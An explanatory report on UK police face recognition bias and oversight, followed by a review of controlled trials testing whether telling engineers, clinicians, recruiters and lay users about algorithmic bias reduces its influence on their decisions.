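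These findings weaken the government's second argument. The police had reissued their guidance because of the bias, yet the inspectors still found officers unaware of its most basic point. The report does not show that most checks fail, and the inspectors apparently did not estimate how many false matches get past both the operator and the officer. Measuring that would require testing checkers on matches already known to be true or false, as researchers do in experiments.

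Poor records make the checks harder to assess. The inspectors found that police do not always log their searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. A few months earlier, the ICO had audited five forces and found weaker compliance for retrospective searches than for live ones, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*.

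According to inspectors' figures reported by CaraComp, British police made 291,341 retrospective face recognition searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. The total may include searches of other databases, so the 74% may not be comparable with the earlier figures. If it is, the tool was returning matches more often than before the brief correction in 2024, and more than five times as often as during it. Nothing in the figures suggests that police went back to a strict threshold after the public learned of the bias.

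### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use during 2026, but it is unclear whether police have switched to it. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which suggests that police were using the old one at least at the time of the inspection.

The promise of "no statistically significant bias" means little without the threshold, the number of searches and the false positive rates for each group. The National Physical Laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant at the threshold police use. By that standard the old algorithm would have passed at a threshold of 0.85, where the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, because the test produced too few false matches to rule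 out chance. The new algorithm may well be much better, but a generally accurate algorithm can still have large gaps between groups. CaraComp cites a finding that the top-performing system of March 2025 had a false positive rate for elderly West African women 358 times its rate for middle-aged men from Eastern Europe. Those two groups were presumably among the extremes, so the figure exaggerates the typical gap.

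On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors' report, the government announced new laws on police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises "tough new safeguards" and an independent watchdog to oversee current and future technologies. The inspectors agreed that the law had fallen behind. They found that the lack of a comprehensive legal framework for face recognition makes it harder for forces to know when they may use it and what protection the public needs.

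How much the watchdog helps will depend on what it can demand. The ICO was already in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, but they still kept the bias from it. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, responded to the 2025 disclosure by saying that meaningful oversight requires "transparency and the timely publication of relevant research". For a search tool, that transparency would have to cover the threshold and any decision to change it.

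## Experiments on telling developers and users about bias

Controlled trials can measure the effect of knowing about bias by itself, because researchers randomly choose who receives the information and then compare the results. IBM, Microsoft and Meta corrected biased products under outside pressure, so their cases cannot isolate this effect.

The trials differ in what they tell people. Suppose a hospital's model overestimates the risk of pneumonia in elderly patients. A doctor who uses it could know about:

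- Bias in general: AI models can misjudge some groups of patients more than others.
- The specific bias: this model misjudges pneumonia in elderly patients.
- Its size and direction: for patients over 80, the model's estimate is on average 30 points too high.
- What to do: for patients over 80, make a diagnosis from the X-ray and tests before looking at the estimate.

A doctor who knows only that AI can be biased has no way to tell which estimates to doubt.

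### Reminders and technical advice for engineers

The main trial with developers is *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Most took part through a graded assignment on a university training course, and the others were freelancers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information found on a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. All 20,000 had taken the same standardised test, so the researchers knew their actual scores. The programs also scored pairs of candidates who were identical except for their sex.

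The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

1. The control group received training data with a realistic flaw: the people in it were not representative of those the program would score.
2. The second group received representative data.
3. The third received the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data.

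Within each group, they also varied the rewards for good predictions.

Better data reduced bias, and Cowgill and colleagues concluded that flawed data had caused most of the bias. But a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Engineers with better data spent more hours on their programs and responded more to the rewards, probably because each extra hour improved the results more.

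The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less scattered rather than less biased. The difference follows from a standard formula for the average squared error of a set of predictions:

**mean squared error = bias² + variance**

Bias here is the average prediction minus the true value, and variance measures how much the predictions differ from one another. Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and three engineers' programs predict 230, 240 and 250. The bias is −20 and the variance is about 67, so the mean squared error is about 400 + 67 = 467. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, their programs might predict 238, 240 and 242. The mean squared error falls to about 400 + 3 = 403, but the predictions are still 20 points too low on average.

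Giving engineers the technical paper had mixed results. Those who understood it reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The success of those who understood the paper is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because they were not a random sample and may have been better programmers to begin with.

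Engineers who were women, belonged to minorities or had low scores on a test of unconscious bias did not write less biased programs than other engineers. However, programs written by men tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men's programs.

A company that relied on reminders would therefore probably get more careful programs with much the same bias. Cowgill and colleagues warn that many of their results may be specific to this task. The experiment also ended when the engineers handed in their work, so it does not show how a team responds when it finds bias in a product that customers already use. The Optum case suggests that this response depends partly on what those customers want to buy.

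### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

Clinicians usually cannot change a biased model, but they can overrule it. American regulators have encouraged developers to provide explanations of their models' reasoning so that clinicians can review it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect patients from a biased model, using 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants recruited in 13 American states.

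Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, together with their test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinician judged the likelihood of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without a model's advice. The next six came with advice, from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased one in the other three. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

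In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the University of Michigan's account of the study, Malcom and Smith describe one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. The table shows how often the clinicians' diagnoses were right.

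| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The figure without a model is for all the clinicians together. Without heat maps, the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or about one extra mistake per clinician over the nine judgements each made with its advice. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, most of the loss came from false positives, diagnoses of diseases that patients did not have.

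Heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit remains possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave over a third of the loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the heat maps obviously wrong and had expected clinicians to notice.

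According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Jabbour and colleagues did not tell them about the bias, so the trial tested whether people can discover a specific bias from an explanation, not whether they can act on a bias they already know about. People in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had similar trouble when shown heat maps of a dog-breed classifier. Radiologists might have done better than the clinicians in the trial, since they spend more time interpreting images.

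Heat maps may add little even when a model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on explanations, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing a model's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant further improvement.

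### Screening applicants with biased advice

Employers often say that a recruiter, not the software, makes the final choice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The paper's experiment tested how much such review protects against a racially biased tool.

The 528 American participants were members of the public, though many had some experience of hiring or managing people. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two belonged to the same minority group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two people from one group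 and one from the other.

The first round had no AI advice. The next three had simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers set the moderate bias at the level they measured in real models that rank CVs. These are the results for high-status jobs.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
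|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. The advice influenced even people who thought it was poor. Advice that was severely biased against white candidates for high-status jobs made participants about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice.

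University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that people can recognise AI bias but that this awareness is too weak to cancel the bias's effect, which the experiment does not quite show. Nobody told participants that the advice was biased, and each saw only one round of moderate bias, so they had no chance to notice a pattern. Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants also had little reason to reject the advice in any single round.

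Wilson and colleagues also tested a form of training. Half the participants took an implicit association test before they saw any CVs, and the other half took it afterwards. The test measured how strongly they associated race with social status by timing them as they sorted words and pictures. Some companies use such tests to make staff aware of their unconscious bias.

Among people who took the test first, the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs was about 13 points higher. The university's article describes this as a 13% drop in bias, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The order of the tasks did have a significant effect, which depended on the status of the job. The researchers also did not find that the test made people follow biased advice less. The test may have revealed the experiment's purpose, which the researchers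 had tried to conceal.

### Describing a risk or recommending an action

If people tend to copy advice, its designers could change the wording instead of trying to make people more suspicious. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

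One group of participants received no advice. The others received advice from either an unbiased model or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction to call the police or call for medical help, or a description that flagged the call for risk of violence or left it unflagged.

The next table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police on African American men than on white men, or on Muslim men than on men whose religion the summary did not mention. For example, if a group called the police on 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean it called the police on about 40% of African American men.

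| Advice | Clinicians: African American | Clinicians: Muslim | Others: African American | Others: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for the biased instruction differ significantly from 1. The instruction biased even participants with clinical training. Participants given the description showed no significant bias in their decisions, although nobody had warned them about the model.

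Among clinicians who saw the biased description, the confidence interval for African American men runs from 0.76 to 1.65, so an effect as large as that of the instruction remains possible. The summaries also stated race openly, which may have made participants more cautious. Implying race through a name or an accent might have produced more bias.

The description may also have worked by making all advice easier to ignore. Participants without clinical training did not significantly follow either model's flags, so a good model would have helped them little. Among clinicians, a flag from the unbiased model raised the odds of calling the police by 57%, while a flag from the biased model had no significant effect. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have flagged so many calls that clinicians stopped believing it. If so, clinicians might not have noticed a bias that did not raise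 the total number of flags.

### Telling users which group is at a disadvantage

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) told people how a model was biased. Their 350 participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The model predicted that 60% of men would, but only 40% of women. Some participants saw applications that stated gender, while others saw applications that named a college instead, in which case the model marked down applicants from women's colleges.

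Participants judged ten applicants, received information about the bias and then judged ten more. They learned the four-fifths rule, the approval rates for men and women, and that the model had failed the rule's test. Some of the participants who saw applicants' colleges also received a chart showing which colleges were associated with women. About 60% of participants saw each prediction explained by a bar chart of how much each detail had raised or lowered the applicant's chances.

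Before anyone mentioned bias, the explanations made decisions less fair. People who could see that gender had counted against an applicant were more likely to call the model unfair, yet they approved fewer women than people who saw no explanations did. With colleges, the explanations also made decisions less fair, but they did not help people notice the unfairness. The bar charts may have given people reasons to accept the model's predictions.

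Telling participants about the bias, without explanations, did not significantly change how equally they approved men and women, even when they also learned which colleges were associated with women. Those who learned about the colleges did become more likely to call the model unfair. When participants also had explanations, the information led them to approve more women. In the version with colleges, this significantly narrowed the gap between women's and men's approval rates. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, partly because participants approved more applicants who were unlikely to repay.

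This success was limited, because people given both the explanations and the information made decisions no fairer than people given neither. The information seems mostly to have undone the harm from the explanations. Every participant also received some information about bias between the two rounds, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of that information from the effect of practice.

The participants' comments help explain why knowing about the bias so often failed to change their decisions. One who worried about discrimination wrote that they "don't quite know how to discern that from these charts". Some could not remember which colleges were for women. Another trusted the model anyway, writing that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Among five men and five women, approving one more woman would have closed the gap. Participants knew the size and direction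 of the bias, but they saw applicants one at a time and had no rule for choosing which additional woman to approve.

### An apparent success with parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a better result. They asked 48 Americans without legal expertise to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on the Broward County data. Each person made some decisions alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and a chart showing how biased the AI was and against which ethnic group. The advice was simulated and was wrong half the time, and the amount of bias in each chart came from a random number generator.

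For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates, ignoring its direction. The average gap was smallest with the chart. But participants made four times as many decisions with the chart as they did alone, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. For example, someone who judges three of four Black candidates correctly and two of four white ones has a gap of 25 points, which may be due to chance.

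The last column below shows the gap to expect if everyone judged 60% of cases correctly regardless of race. Participants achieved about that accuracy.

| Condition | Decisions | Average racial gap in accuracy | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | About 27 |
| With AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | About 19 |
| With advice and the bias chart | 32 | 11.1 points | About 14 |

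Chance alone could therefore produce the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but the pattern closely matches this calculation. A fairer test would give every condition the same number of decisions.

The trial does provide useful evidence about whether people understand such charts. Although participants watched an introductory video, they identified the amount of bias correctly only 65% of the time and its direction only 60% of the time. They also rated the system as harder to use with the chart. An employer that adds a bias chart to its software cannot assume that staff will know which group is at a disadvantage.

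### Warnings that fail and distrust that goes too far

Warning people about bias in a tool they are about to use can fail to stop it from influencing them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about political and social questions while an AI assistant suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. The participants' own opinions moved towards that side. In the second experiment, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift.

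This was a bias of opinion rather than unequal treatment of groups, so the result may not apply to hiring or lending. The mechanism may also differ, because the suggestions influenced people more when they used them while writing than when they read them as ordinary text. This suggests that including an argument in one's own essay makes it more persuasive. But the outcome resembles that of the Wisconsin court's warnings, which did not change lay people's decisions about bail.

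Warnings could also make people reject correct advice. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. All 20 of its mistakes concern the 30 patients over 80 years old. A doctor who follows all the advice is right 80 times. If a general warning makes her reject 30 pieces of advice at random, she will on average reject 24 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, and be right 62 times. If she knows that the mistakes all concern patients over 80 and rejects the advice on those 30, she will be right 90 times.

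Some recent experiments have found that people distrust AI advice indiscriminately, though they did not test warnings about bias against a group. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overruled an AI's advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two-thirds of the advice they overruled was correct. A high share would be expected if most of the AI's advice was correct. More worryingly, richer displays of the advice changed how often people agreed with it but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

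*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reports an experiment on diagnosing disease with a model whose training data contained too many examples of some outcomes and too few of others. People using this model often kept their own correct answers, but when its correct advice could have helped them, they accepted it less than 30% of the time. People using a model trained on balanced data could tell its good advice from its bad advice better than chance.

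### Which kinds of awareness the trials tested

| Trial | What participants received | Kind of awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues | A reminder | Bias in general | More accurate programs, but little reduction in bias |
| Cowgill and colleagues | A reminder and technical advice | What to do | Less bias among those who understood it, but most did not follow it |
| Wilson and colleagues | A test of their own associations | Bias in general | Uncertain change in preferences |
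| Jabbour and colleagues | Heat maps | A specific bias, if they noticed it | No significant protection |
| Goyal and colleagues | Approval rates for men and women | Size and direction | Little effect alone, some benefit with explanations |
| Daish and colleagues | A bias chart | Size and direction | Smaller gaps, possibly due to chance |

The table omits the study by Adam and colleagues because they changed the wording of the advice without telling anyone about the bias. Their result is still among the more promising ones because users did not have to notice anything, although the change in wording might also weaken good advice.

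None of these trials gave users a tested rule for correcting a known bias, such as giving every rejected applicant from a women's college a second review. Cowgill and colleagues came closest, but they studied developers, and their result suggests that such a rule would have to be easy to follow. It is therefore too early to conclude that telling users about bias cannot work. The trials give more reason to doubt general reminders, and explanations that leave users to find the problem themselves.

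### From the laboratory to the workplace

The engineers' task was the closest to real work, since they wrote working programs for grades or pay. The clinicians had professional training but judged written cases online, with no patient to examine and no harm if they were wrong. Most of the other participants were members of the public with no career or reputation at stake. The effects would therefore probably differ in size in hospitals, banks or recruitment offices.

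It is less clear whether real professionals would resist biased advice better. Clinicians might be more careful because they are responsible for patients, but a heavy workload might make them check less. Adam and colleagues found that clinicians followed biased instructions much as other people did. What inspectors found about police checks of face matches in actual work is not reassuring either.

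Experience with a biased tool could help people notice its bias or make them rely on it more. A recruiter who reads hundreds of recommendations might notice a pattern that nobody could see in three, but she might also get used to accepting them. She also gets little feedback on the people she rejected. Participants spent about 25 minutes on Wilson and colleagues' experiment and about an hour on Daish and colleagues', which is too short to show how reliance on a biased tool changes over months of use.
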